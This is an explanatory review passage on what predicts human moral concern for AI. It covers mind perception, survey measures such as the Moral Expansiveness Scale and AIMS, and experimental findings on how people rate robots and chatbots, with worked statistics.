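# What predicts moral concern for AI: mind perception, substratism, speciesism and perceived threat

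## Moral concern for machines and how its predictors are studied

Moral concern for machines is the attitude that the interests of a robot, chatbot or other artificial entity matter for that entity's own sake. People differ widely in this concern. Two people can read the same description of an AI, and one thinks it would be wrong to harm it while the other thinks it can't be harmed. Psychologists study what else differs between such people, such as their beliefs about machine minds, their attitudes to animals, or their worries about what AI will do to jobs.

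The disagreement persists even when people are told that an AI can sense and feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues told 123 American adults about Corion, an invented artificial assistant that senses its surroundings and has moods ranging from mild irritation to intense excitement. The participants then rated Corion's mental capacities, such as feeling pain and perceiving, from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average) of 26. Evidently, some participants fully accepted the description while others believed little of it.

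### Patients, agents and the moral circle

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Such an entity is a moral patient. Most people would count a dog as one, since whoever kicks it wrongs the dog and not just its owner. Smashing a car wrongs only the owner. *Moral Status*, a chapter on bioethics, plausibly attributes this to cars having no interests, which means nothing can go well or badly for them.

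A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, such as an adult who lies to a friend. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, while a newborn is only a patient. Pauketat and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people tend to see systems like ChatGPT more as moral agents than as moral patients.

The moral circle is the set of entities to which a person grants moral concern. One person's circle might have her family at the center and chickens near the edge, with apple trees outside it. The philosopher Peter Singer has described the circle as widening over history. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarizes his sequence as kin, tribe, nation, humanity and then animals, but whether machines come next is an open question.

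Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain. A thermostat registers heat but presumably is not sentient, unlike a hen that suffers when it breaks a leg. Ordinary usage is looser. In a pilot study by Pauketat and colleagues, 100 people ranked the capacities that go with sentience. Pain, pleasure and moods were prominent, but so were self-awareness, free will and human-like intelligence. Respondents may therefore interpret the word differently if a survey does not define it.

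### Being sentient, seeming sentient and mattering

Psychologists study whether people think an AI is sentient and, separately, whether they care about it. People's beliefs about its sentience may be wrong, but psychologists can study both the beliefs and the concern without knowing whether any machine feels anything.

Pauketat and colleagues report that experts agree no AI is sentient yet, though most think sentient AI is possible, while many laypeople believe it already exists or will arrive before 2030.

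Beliefs about a machine's sentience can also differ greatly with only a small difference in moral concern, as happened in the Corion experiment. A comparison group of 133 people read that Corion had no senses and no moods, and rated its sentience at 6 out of 100, against 69 in the group that read the opposite. Yet the two groups differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on two measures of moral concern. On one of them, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large slightly more than one time in twenty. Part of the gap between belief and concern comes from the design, since the questions about feeling concerned Corion and the questions about moral concern were about robots and AIs in general. A participant could believe that Corion suffers without changing her opinion of other machines.

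People can also care about a machine that they think feels nothing. Most of the philosophical debate ties an AI's moral status to its sentience, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a non-sentient AI could in principle count as a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities on which John Rawls based his political conception of the person. Some survey respondents may have a similar intuition, and a researcher who measured only perceived sentience would miss it.

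### From human groups to animals to robots

Psychologists first studied moral concern by looking at how people treat other people. Around 1990 the psychologist Susan Opotow described moral exclusion, in which people withhold fairness and care from groups they place outside the "scope of justice". Researchers then found that the idea also applied to animals. In 1994 Opotow reported that people who morally excluded beetles were less likely to protect them from harm. Later work on speciesism (giving a being different moral weight because of its species) linked attitudes toward animals to prejudice among humans.

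At least one questionnaire item used to study moral concern for AI came directly from research on concern for other groups. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) lists a measure that asks whether "considerations of fairness apply to" Muslims too, and researchers have used versions of it for Jewish people, Roma people and insects. A year later, a survey used the same sentence with "artificial beings" as the group.

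In the 1990s, researchers showed that people apply social rules to computers much as they do to each other. Engineers and psychologists then studied how people interact with actual robots, with mixed results on moral concern. Children in a 2009 study by Melson and colleagues, which Pauketat recounts, gave a robot dog only slightly less moral standing than a live dog. Adults in a 2008 experiment by Bartneck and Hu were more willing to give intense electric shocks to a robot than to a human, even when the robot protested that the shocks hurt.

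Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed this literature in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*. In August and September 2020 they searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar, screened 2,692 results (including duplicates) and kept 294 books, papers and other items. Philosophers and ethicists led 82 of these, legal scholars 49 and psychologists 20. The oldest item the search found was a 1988 essay by McNally and Inayatullah on the rights of robots. Inayatullah later wrote that colleagues had ridiculed it more than anything else he had published.

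Harris and Anthis used "moral consideration" broadly, to cover both arguments that people should treat robots well for the robots' sake and arguments that cruelty to robots might damage human character. Only the first kind of argument expresses moral concern as defined above. The 192 items that the reviewers could score averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 (forcefully against consideration) to 5 (forcefully in favor). Scholars who think the subject absurd are probably missing from the sample because they do not write about it.

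There was little evidence about the general public. Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in their wording and in whom they asked (one surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association), so the range is a poor guide to typical opinion. There were more experiments, but most tested how a machine's features affected people's concern for it. People showed more concern for robots that looked human, seemed to have emotions, or spoke up when someone hurt them. Hardly any studies had examined which people are concerned, and the review called for studies of "a far wider range of predictors".

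Pauketat and Anthis (2022) answered that call in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, with a survey of 300 Americans, 283 of whom passed an attention check. They borrowed most of their candidate predictors from research on human groups and on animals. The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. The average respondent then encountered robots or AI a few times a year, in person or in the media, and only 4% worked with one. The results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot every day. The literature has grown since, but in late 2025 Pauketat and colleagues still described research on moral consideration of AI as relatively sparse.

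Much of this work comes from the Sentience Institute, an American research organization that regards widening the moral circle as a way to prevent suffering on a vast scale. However, the group preregisters its studies, publishing its hypotheses before collecting data, and has reported that many of its own predictions failed.

### Reading the numbers

A few statistics recur throughout this research. Most of them can be explained with an example in which five invented people each answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

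| Person | Believes AI can feel | Likes science fiction | Moral concern for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 5 |

People who believe more strongly that AI can feel also tend to show more concern. A **correlation** measures this tendency on a scale from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). To calculate it here, we multiply how far each person is above or below the average of 3 on one question by the same distance on the other, then add up the results to get 8. The largest possible sum for scores with this spread is 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or .80.

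Squaring the correlation gives the **variance explained**, here .64. About 64% of the variation in concern among the five people goes along with variation in their belief. "Explained" does not mean that the belief produced the concern.

Liking science fiction also correlates with concern, at .70. But people who like science fiction also tend to believe AI can feel (the two correlate at .80), so the two predictors may carry much the same information. Regression separates them by estimating how concern changes with each predictor while the others are held fixed. The result for each is a **standardized regression coefficient**, written β, which is the number of standard deviations by which concern changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation. In the example, β is .67 for belief and .17 for science fiction. Together they explain 65% of the variance, one point more than belief alone.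 A predictor that correlates strongly with concern can therefore have a coefficient near zero, depending on which other predictors are in the model.

The share of variance explained also depends on the outcome. The full set of predictors in Pauketat and Anthis explained 70% of the variance in whether people exclude AIs from considerations of fairness, but only 17% of the variance in the overall breadth of their moral circles. Adding a predictor never lowers this share, even if the predictor is useless, so researchers also report a figure adjusted downward for the number of predictors. The adjusted figures were 66% and 7%.

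All of this assumes that the questionnaire measures each attitude consistently. Researchers usually ask several questions about each attitude and average the answers, and **Cronbach's alpha** indicates how closely the answers to those questions are related. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, its standardized form is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Three questions with an average correlation of .25 give an alpha of .50, which is poor; most researchers want .70 or more. In the 2022 survey, alpha was .89 for the scale measuring substratism (giving an entity less moral weight because its material is non-biological) but only .50 for the scale measuring identity threat (the sense that AI endangers what makes humans distinctive). Unreliable scales weaken correlations, so if identity threat truly correlated at .60 with a perfectly measured outcome, a scale with a reliability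 of .50 would show a correlation of about .42. When an unreliable scale fails to predict anything, the cause may therefore be its unreliability. A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure what the researcher intended, because answers can correlate strongly even when the questions measure something else.

**Factor analysis** groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the theory that each group reflects one underlying attitude. When Pauketat and Anthis applied it, questions about the thinking abilities of present and future AIs formed a single group. Questions about feelings formed two, one for present AIs and one for future ones, so respondents apparently held separate attitudes about whether present and future AIs feel.

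### Predictors and causes

A predictor is anything that improves a guess about how much moral concern someone will show. Some predictors are characteristics of the person, such as age, a taste for science fiction or a preference for social hierarchy. Others are features of the AI, which are much easier to test because an experimenter can change them. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) gave each participant 13 choice tasks involving AIs with randomly assigned features. Participants favored an AI with a human-like body about 16 percentage points more often than one with no body, and an AI that made moral judgments "to a great extent" about 24 points more often than one that made none. Because the assignment was random, the features caused these differences rather than anything about the participants.

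The Corion experiment has the same strength. Random assignment determined who read about a feeling machine, so the description must have caused the difference in concern between the groups, beyond what chance would produce. But people who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as far more autonomous, though the text had not mentioned autonomy. The added concern could have come through the belief that Corion had feelings, the belief that it was autonomous, or both.

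Surveys of personal traits give weaker evidence about causes. In the 2022 survey, stronger science-fiction fans were less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations of fairness (β = −.36). Stories about robots may make people care about robots, people who already care about robots may seek out the stories, or something the survey did not measure, such as a vivid imagination, may lead to both. Pauketat and Anthis controlled for age, income and politics, but this rules out only those factors as explanations.

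A predictor can also correlate strongly with an outcome simply because the two are similar. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans will probably deny that fairness applies to them, but the correlation between those answers does little to explain why people hold either view.

Experiments could settle only some of these questions. A researcher can change what participants believe about an AI by having them read a paragraph, as with Corion, but cannot randomly assign them a childhood of reading novels about robots or a lifelong preference for hierarchy. For traits like these, the best available evidence would come from following the same people for years to see whether the trait or the concern changes first.

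## How moral concern for artificial entities is measured

Researchers cannot observe moral concern directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. They may ask people which beings they feel obliged to care about, which laws they would support, or whether they would give up money. The answers do not always agree, so whether someone counts as concerned depends partly on the question. For example, a person may think it wrong to torture a robot but refuse to sign a petition on robots' behalf.

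### Lists and circles

One of the simplest measures is a checklist. In 2009 the psychologist Simon Laham gave people a list of entities and counted how many they judged worthy of moral consideration. People asked to choose which entities to exclude ended up with larger moral circles than people asked to choose which to include, presumably because they tended not to select entities they were unsure about. A checklist also can't show degrees of concern, because every included entity counts equally.

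The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016, measures degrees of moral concern. Respondents place each entity in the inner circle (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the moral boundary (0), and the researcher adds up the points. For their 2022 study, Pauketat and Anthis shortened the list to 12 entities and included machines. Six were human, from a family member to a murderer. The others were a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree, a coral reef, a robot and an AI.

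The total ranges from 0 to 36 and is a poor measure of concern for machines in particular. Someone who leaves the robot and the AI outside her moral circle but puts the other ten entities in the inner circle scores 30, while someone who puts all 12 on the fringes scores 12, even though he grants machines more concern. Researchers interested in machines should therefore look at those two items separately.

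### Fairness, rights and money

Measures of the scope of justice come from the research on moral exclusion that Opotow began. Pauketat and Anthis asked respondents to rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including one about whether considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. The researchers reversed the scores, so a high average means the person excludes AIs, which is why the measure correlates negatively with other measures of concern.

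Other survey questions measure support for legal rights. Lima and colleagues wrote a set of possible AI rights for a 2020 survey, and Pauketat and Anthis used six of them, each rated from 1 to 5. One is "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI." Lima and colleagues found that people favored protection from cruelty, and that describing AIs as fully autonomous raised support for other rights, such as holding assets. Support for these two kinds of rights may reflect different attitudes. Companies can also hold assets, and few people think they can suffer, so support for an AI's right to own property need not reflect concern for the AI.

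Activism scales measure what people say they would do. Pauketat and Anthis had respondents rate statements such as "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI" from 1 to 7. They began with three statements in favor of AIs and three about protecting people from them, and expected anyone who agreed with the first three to reject the others. But people who would campaign for robots were also more willing to sign a petition against harmful ones. The researchers suspected that the wording had confused people and dropped the three statements about protecting people. Another explanation is that some people are willing to sign petitions in general, or tend to agree with any statement.

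Giving any of these answers costs participants nothing. Pauketat and Anthis therefore also paid each participant a $2 bonus and let them donate any part of it to one of five organizations. Participants gave 29 cents on average. These donations are at best an indirect measure of concern for AIs, because none of the five organizations exists mainly to protect them. The two most popular choices were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, and the other three work on risks to the long-term future.

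### Measures designed for robots

Most of the measures above were first developed for humans or animals, but Banks and Bowman built one for social robots. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists the scale's 18 final items. They fall under headings such as care (for example, whether people ought to help the robot with its goals), fairness ("This robot should be treated as an equal") and authority ("This robot should be respected"). The scale is broader than moral concern as defined here. A person can respect a robot as a feat of engineering without thinking that anything matters to the robot. People can also care about a being without treating it as an equal, as most dog owners do.

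An older instrument, the Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots, focuses on the respondent's own conduct. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) describes an experiment in which people worked on a puzzle with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and filled in a 30-item version. Every item began with "I would", but 12 of them had originally begun with "I wouldn't", and the researchers reversed the scores for those 12.

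Thirty items are too many when each participant must judge many entities. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses two questions: how morally wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity, and how far the entity deserves moral concern. Respondents answer each from 0 to 100, and the score is the average. Cronbach's alpha was .88, which for two questions implies that the answers correlated at about .79. The second question measures moral concern more directly than the first, since a respondent might think it wrong to smash a delivery robot simply because it belongs to someone.

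Studies of robot abuse have the same ambiguity. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched a video of people mistreating a robot, then judged whether the treatment was morally acceptable, considered the same actions toward an animal, and said whether robots should have legal protection. People can favor legal protection because they worry about property, or about what cruelty does to the person who commits it. Open-ended questions at least let them explain their reasons.

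*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), another study of robot abuse, also measured anger and social distance. The average score was 5.7 for physical closeness, such as standing next to the robot, but 3.2 for accepting it as a buddy or similar. Willingness to stand next to a machine is weak evidence of concern, since people also stand next to machines they have no moral concern for.

*Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* uses stories instead of rating scales. It analyzes 1,395 stories by 465 respondents about how humans might treat robots morally or immorally, looking for signs that the writer saw the robot as a moral patient. These signs were about equally common whatever the robot's shape. Yet in the choice experiment described earlier, a human-like body made people favor an AI more often. One reason may be that asking people to write about the moral treatment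 of a robot already invites them to imagine a moral patient, whereas making them choose between two AIs reveals small preferences.

### Whether the measures capture one thing

Pauketat and Anthis designed their 2022 study partly to find out whether such measures are interchangeable. They recruited paid participants through the research platform Prolific. Participants read a definition of "artificial beings" and "robots/AI" that covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs, whether existing now or in the future. They answered the questions about predictors first, then those about moral concern, and finally decided about the donation. The researchers randomized the order of the scales within each stage.

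The table gives the average for each outcome and the outcome's correlation with scope of justice. The average scope of justice score was 5.0 out of 7, which is on the side of the midpoint that indicates exclusion.

| Outcome | Possible range | Average | Correlation with scope of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, current AIs | 0 to 100 | 36.4 | −.41 |
| Mind perception, future AIs | 0 to 100 | 54.8 | −.58 |
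| Value of current AIs' feelings | 1 to 7 | 1.92 | −.59 |
| Value of future AIs' feelings | 1 to 7 | 3.15 | −.77 |
| Moral expansiveness | 0 to 36 | 17.3 | −.26 |
| Activism for AI rights | 1 to 7 | 2.67 | −.80 |
| Support for AI policies | 1 to 5 | 2.50 | −.81 |
| Donation | $0 to $2 | $0.29 | −.15 |

Scope of justice and policy support are nearly the same measure. They correlate at −.81, or about −.90 after correcting for the unreliability of the two scales (alphas of .91 and .89). Activism correlates with both almost as strongly. It therefore makes little difference which of the three a researcher uses, and the same result on all three does not amount to three independent findings.

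Moral expansiveness is much less correlated with the other measures, as expected from how it is scored. Donations hardly correlate with any measure. Their strongest correlation, with moral expansiveness, is .17, or about 3% of the variance. Participants had no charity for AIs to give to, so this result is not evidence that people who express concern for AI won't act on it. The small bonus and the choice among mostly unfamiliar organizations may also have added noise.

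The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 38 questions that measured all of these outcomes except donations. Of the models they tried, with one to six factors, the six-factor model fitted best. One index of misfit fell from .139 with one factor to .069 with six, and values below about .08 are conventionally acceptable. Adding factors nearly always improves the fit, but a comparison with random data also supported using six. On another index, the six-factor model reached .88, slightly below the usual minimum of .90. The model describes the answers of these 283 people reasonably well, but a new sample might not reproduce it exactly.

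The six factors were:

- practical consideration, which covers scope of justice, activism, policy support and the value of future AIs' feelings
- comfortable expansion, which covers concern for seven fairly familiar entities, from a neighbor to a chicken
- novel expansion, which covers concern for apple trees, robots and AIs
- the emotions of current AIs, together with the value of their feelings
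- the emotions of future AIs
- the thinking abilities of current and future AIs

Pauketat and Anthis grouped these factors into three broader dimensions. Practical consideration is one dimension by itself, the two kinds of expansion form "psychological expansion", and the last three factors form "mind perception". This grouping is their interpretation, not the result of a further calculation.

The robot and AI items from the Moral Expansiveness Scale fitted two factors about equally well. Placing a robot inside the moral circle correlated about as strongly with supporting rights for AIs as with placing an apple tree inside the circle. This suggests that concern for machines is not just an extension of a general tendency to care about many things.

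The results also support treating mind perception separately from moral concern. Pauketat and Anthis counted it as one form of moral consideration, but most of the mind perception questions formed their own factors. The following sections therefore treat perceived mind as a possible predictor of concern.

The practical dimension may look more unified than it is. After the researchers dropped the three activism items, nearly all of its remaining statements were favorable to AIs. Participants who tend to agree with statements in general would therefore appear concerned on all three measures, which would raise the correlations among those measures. A scale with equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable statements would help to distinguish moral concern from a tendency to agree.

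Participants differed in degree across many measures at once. In the best cluster solution, 63 people were high on most kinds of moral consideration, 110 were low and 110 were in between. The high group also felt more positive emotions toward AIs.

### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey estimates how common attitudes toward artificial entities are in the population. A sample of a few hundred online volunteers can't show this, although it can show which attitudes go together. For the first wave, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

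Most of the questions are about "sentient robots/AIs", and the questionnaire defines "sentient" for respondents. The researchers average the answers into indices, four of which relate to moral concern. The treatment index has six statements, such as "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong." The malevolence index has three about protecting AIs from sadists, vengeful people and blackmailers. The activism index has nine, from support for welfare standards to joining a demonstration. The fourth index covers how much moral concern respondents think they should show for each of 11 kinds of AI, including cleaning robots, language algorithms and exact digital copies of human brains.

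Another index, called caution, averages support for three bans, one of them on developing sentience in AI. A person might support that ban to spare machines from suffering or to protect humans from them. In the 2021 data, caution did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs, so it should not be used as a measure of moral concern.

Overall, the public showed more concern than the researchers had predicted in forecasts published beforehand. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% that they deserve a place in the moral circle, but only about a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs is among the world's most important social issues. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines this wave with two samples from 2023 (3,500 people in total). It gives figures of 71% for respect and 38% for legal rights, so people seem more willing to grant AIs decent treatment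 than legal standing.

These percentages exclude respondents who chose "no opinion", an average of 17% on the treatment questions in 2021. If that rate held for each question, about 62% of all respondents endorsed respect and about 40% endorsed a place in the moral circle. For the indices, the researchers counted "no opinion" as the midpoint of the scale, so an average near the midpoint can come from people who are ambivalent or who have never thought about the issue.

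*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that moral concern rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that only nine of the 93 items and indices it compared between the main waves had changed significantly, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two waves. The only change in moral concern it singles out is an increase for animal-like companion robots. Concern for some other kinds of AI rose a little, while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell, but these shifts were small enough to be chance.

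*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how 1,099 people from the researchers' usual national panels and 1,510 people from Prolific answered the questionnaire in its third wave, in late 2024. Although the researchers had paid for Prolific's "representative sample" option, the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific group showed less moral concern, averaging 2.5 on the index covering 11 kinds of AI, against 2.9 in the national sample. The demographic differences that the researchers measured, including politics and experience with AI, accounted for only about 4% of that gap.

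This matters for much of the research in the field, including the 2022 study, which recruited all its participants from Prolific. Their average concern may be lower than the public's. The correlations between measures could still be accurate, since a sample can score lower on everything without changing which attitudes go together, but this needs to be checked.

The national sample may not be the more accurate one. It scored higher on all six indices compared, including concern for AIs, activism on their behalf and seeing them as a threat. People who care more about AIs might also fear them more, but a stronger tendency to agree with survey statements would produce the same pattern on most of the indices.

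### What the answers mean

The headline figures from AIMS concern AIs that are assumed to be sentient. A respondent can agree that torturing a sentient AI is wrong while believing that no AI will ever be sentient. In the 2024 national sample, 17% thought that sentient AIs already existed, and 25% thought they were impossible. The 71% who endorsed respect for sentient AIs in 2023 may be expressing a view about sentience in general, and they could have quite different attitudes toward the chatbots on their phones. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents might support sentient AIs in principle and still oppose AI rights generally.

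Removing the word "sentient" creates a different problem, because respondents then have to decide what kind of machine they are judging. When asked in the 2022 study whether AIs' feelings were worth as much as human feelings, the same people gave current AIs 1.92 out of 7 and future AIs 3.15. The two answers correlated at only .59. A question that doesn't specify current or future AIs could produce either result, depending on what the respondent has in mind. Concern also varies with the kind of AI. In AIMS, exact digital copies of human brains were among the entities that received more concern than others.

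Verbs and adjectives can also bias people's answers. "Torture" implies a victim who suffers, and most people oppose it on principle. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the worry that people may agree with statements out of habit or to appear moral. They take some reassurance from respondents also endorsing less flattering statements, such as that AIs should be subservient to humans, but this is weak reassurance because someone who agrees with everything would endorse those statements too.

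Some respondents may not take the subject seriously. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but they miss those who read carefully and find the question silly. The "no opinion" rate was 17% on the treatment of sentient AIs, compared with 4% on animals and 5% on the environment, which suggests that many people had no settled view. Those who did answer may have formed their views on the spot.

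Behavior would be a useful test of sincerity. Respondents in 2021 opposed torturing sentient AIs but showed little willingness to join a demonstration against their mistreatment. Their opposition may still have been sincere, since many people who oppose cruelty to animals have never demonstrated against it either. A better test might let participants donate to an organization that works only on AI welfare, or give up time or money to spare a particular machine from harm.

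It is also unclear whether the measures work outside the United States. AIMS and the 2022 study surveyed only Americans, and terms like "moral circle" and "rights" may not translate exactly. Before comparing average concern in two countries, such as Japan and the United States, a researcher would need to show that the questions group together in the same way in both. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from how people understood the questions.

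Comparisons over time face a similar difficulty. AIMS surveys successive samples of the population, so it can't show whether an individual's concern is stable from one year to the next. The machines people picture when they read "robots/AIs" have probably changed. In the 2024 national sample, 29% said they had held a conversation with a robot or AI, and that experience could change what the same questions bring to mind. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025, and any shift in its averages could reflect a change in people's concern or in the machines they imagine.

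## Perceived agency and perceived experience

People may differ in their concern for a machine because they attribute different mental capacities to it. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets lonely, for example, has a reason to be kind to it. Psychologists call this attribution mind perception, whether or not the entity has the capacities. They usually divide it into perceived agency (the attributed capacity to think, plan and act) and perceived experience (the attributed capacity to feel, for instance, pain, fear or joy).

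### Thirteen characters, two dimensions

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) derived this division from an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

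Each respondent picked one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 pairs of characters. The five-point scale ran from one character having much more of the capacity to the other having much more, with both equal at the midpoint. Eighteen questions covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments, such as which character to save from destruction. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

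The researchers averaged each character's scores on each capacity and looked for capacities that ranked the characters similarly. Characters who scored high on hunger also tended to score high on fear and pain, but ranking them by self-control gave a different order. Factor analysis reduced the 18 capacities to two dimensions. Experience covers 11 capacities, most clearly hunger, fear and pain. Agency covers the other seven, most clearly self-control, morality and memory. The first factor accounted for 88% of the variance and the second for only 8%, so the two dimensions overlap a good deal, and respondents were largely seeing more mind in some characters than in others.

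God scored high on agency and low on experience. The robot had a similar profile, with lower scores. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, the robot's agency score fell between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, and its experience score was close to the dead woman's.

Gray and colleagues then compared these scores with the personal judgments. Participants thought characters rated higher in agency deserved more punishment if they had caused a death (a correlation of .82, against .22 for experience). They found it more painful to imagine harming characters rated higher in experience (.85, against .26 for agency). Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to being a moral agent, and perceived experience to being a moral patient. If they are right, people should hold a robot like Kismet somewhat responsible for what it does and feel little reluctance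 to harm it.

The claim about moral patients has been influential, but the evidence for it comes only from the question about harm. Moral concern also seems to be measured by two other questions, about which character respondents would save and which they would make happy. Answers to both correlated with agency as well as experience.

These correlations also compare characters rather than respondents. On average, respondents found it harder to harm the characters who seemed to feel more, but a person who sees more feeling in Kismet than her neighbor does might be no more reluctant to harm it. Gray and colleagues did compare groups of respondents on how much mind they saw, and found, for example, that Republicans rated the robot lower on agency than Democrats did. But only 23 of their 234 group comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12.

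### Fourteen AIs compared with rocks, ants and people

Kismet was only one robot, and respondents judged it long before ChatGPT was released. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* covers 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Its 975 American participants, recruited through Prolific, each rated a random half of the 26 entities after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

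Participants answered two questions about each attribute on a scale from 0 to 100. For agency, they rated how far the entity can make plans and work toward goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated its capacity for pain and for pleasure. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they answered the questions described earlier, on harm and moral concern.

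| Attribute | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.0 (rock) | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays Diplomacy) | 93.7 |
| Experience | 3.6 (plate) | 4.9 (Roomba, a robot vacuum) | 16.9 (Jennie) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | 9.3 (plate) | 23.2 (Roomba) | 54.6 (Tesla's self-driving car) | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | 11.7 (rock) | 18.4 (Roomba) | 35.9 (Jennie) | 95.4 |

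All the AIs scored between the inanimate objects and the ant on perceived agency. Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy, did not differ significantly from a chicken or a toddler. The ant may have scored well because its description mentioned building nests and defending a colony, which fits a question about working toward goals.

Kismet's far higher position in 2007 may have more to do with the method than with a change in attitudes. The 2007 respondents compared characters in pairs, and the measure of agency included memory and communication, which people readily attribute to machines.

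Scores for experience were much lower. Participants rated ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock, and most of the other AIs barely higher. Jennie scored highest of the AIs, but far below an ant. But an average near zero can hide a minority who disagree. In an earlier national survey that *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites, 10% of respondents believed ChatGPT was sentient.

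Participants granted every AI more moral patiency than a rock but much less than an ant. The Roomba's score did not differ significantly from a hard drive's. The rock scored 11.7, and since hardly anyone thinks rocks can suffer, some of each AI's score probably reflects something other than concern for the AI.

In a regression on the AI ratings, 10 more points of perceived experience went with 4.3 more points of moral patiency, compared with 2.0 more for perceived agency, each with the other held fixed. Experience was the stronger predictor of patiency, as the 2007 account implies. But it also predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did (2.6 points against 2.8), which the account does not imply.

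This regression addresses why people differ more directly than the 2007 correlations do, because it uses individual ratings. But it still mixes differences between people judging the same AI with differences in how one person judges several AIs. Perceived agency and experience together explained only 18% of the variance in the AIs' moral patiency, perhaps partly because ratings of experience were so uniformly low that they varied too little to predict much.

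### Why the rankings on mind and morality differ

Perceived mind does not fully determine moral judgments. Cicero scored highest of the AIs on perceived agency, but on moral agency, or responsibility for harm, it scored above only the Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The self-driving car scored highest of the AIs on moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee.

The researchers suggest that the stakes explain this. A self-driving car can kill someone, and a companion or mental health chatbot can do serious psychological damage, whereas a program that cheats at a board game does little harm. People may also blame a car partly because they can't tell which of its makers or operators is responsible. Another possibility is that people dislike machines making moral decisions and so scrutinize the ones that do.

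Having a body seems to matter for moral patiency. Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the self-driving car scored highest, and all four have bodies. The car scored high even though participants saw it as no more able to feel than most of the other AIs. Harm to a car is easier to picture than harm to a program. Cars are also expensive and carry people, so some participants may have been thinking of the owner or passengers. A supplementary analysis suggested that attributions to owners and developers were unlikely to explain the findings, though the study did not measure those attributions directly.

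Perceived experience and agency explain only part of the difference in moral patiency between Jennie and the Roomba. Jennie scored 12 points higher on experience, which the regression associates with about 5 more points of moral patiency, but the actual difference was 17.5 points. Agency can't explain the rest, because Jennie scored lowest on it of all the AIs. Looking like a puppy presumably raised Jennie's moral patiency in ways that the questions about mind did not capture.

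The river is an even clearer exception, because participants saw almost no mind in it but gave it high moral patiency. They may have valued the river for its own sake or thought about the fish and the people downstream. The corporation also scored higher than the AIs, although participants thought it had little experience.

Participants also granted AIs less moral patiency than non-AIs at the same level of perceived mind. For an entity with 40 points of agency and 15 of experience, the estimated gap in the regression is about 12 points. The river may account for part of this gap, because it was one of the few non-AIs with so little perceived experience and had an unusually high moral patiency score among them.

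### Whether two dimensions are enough

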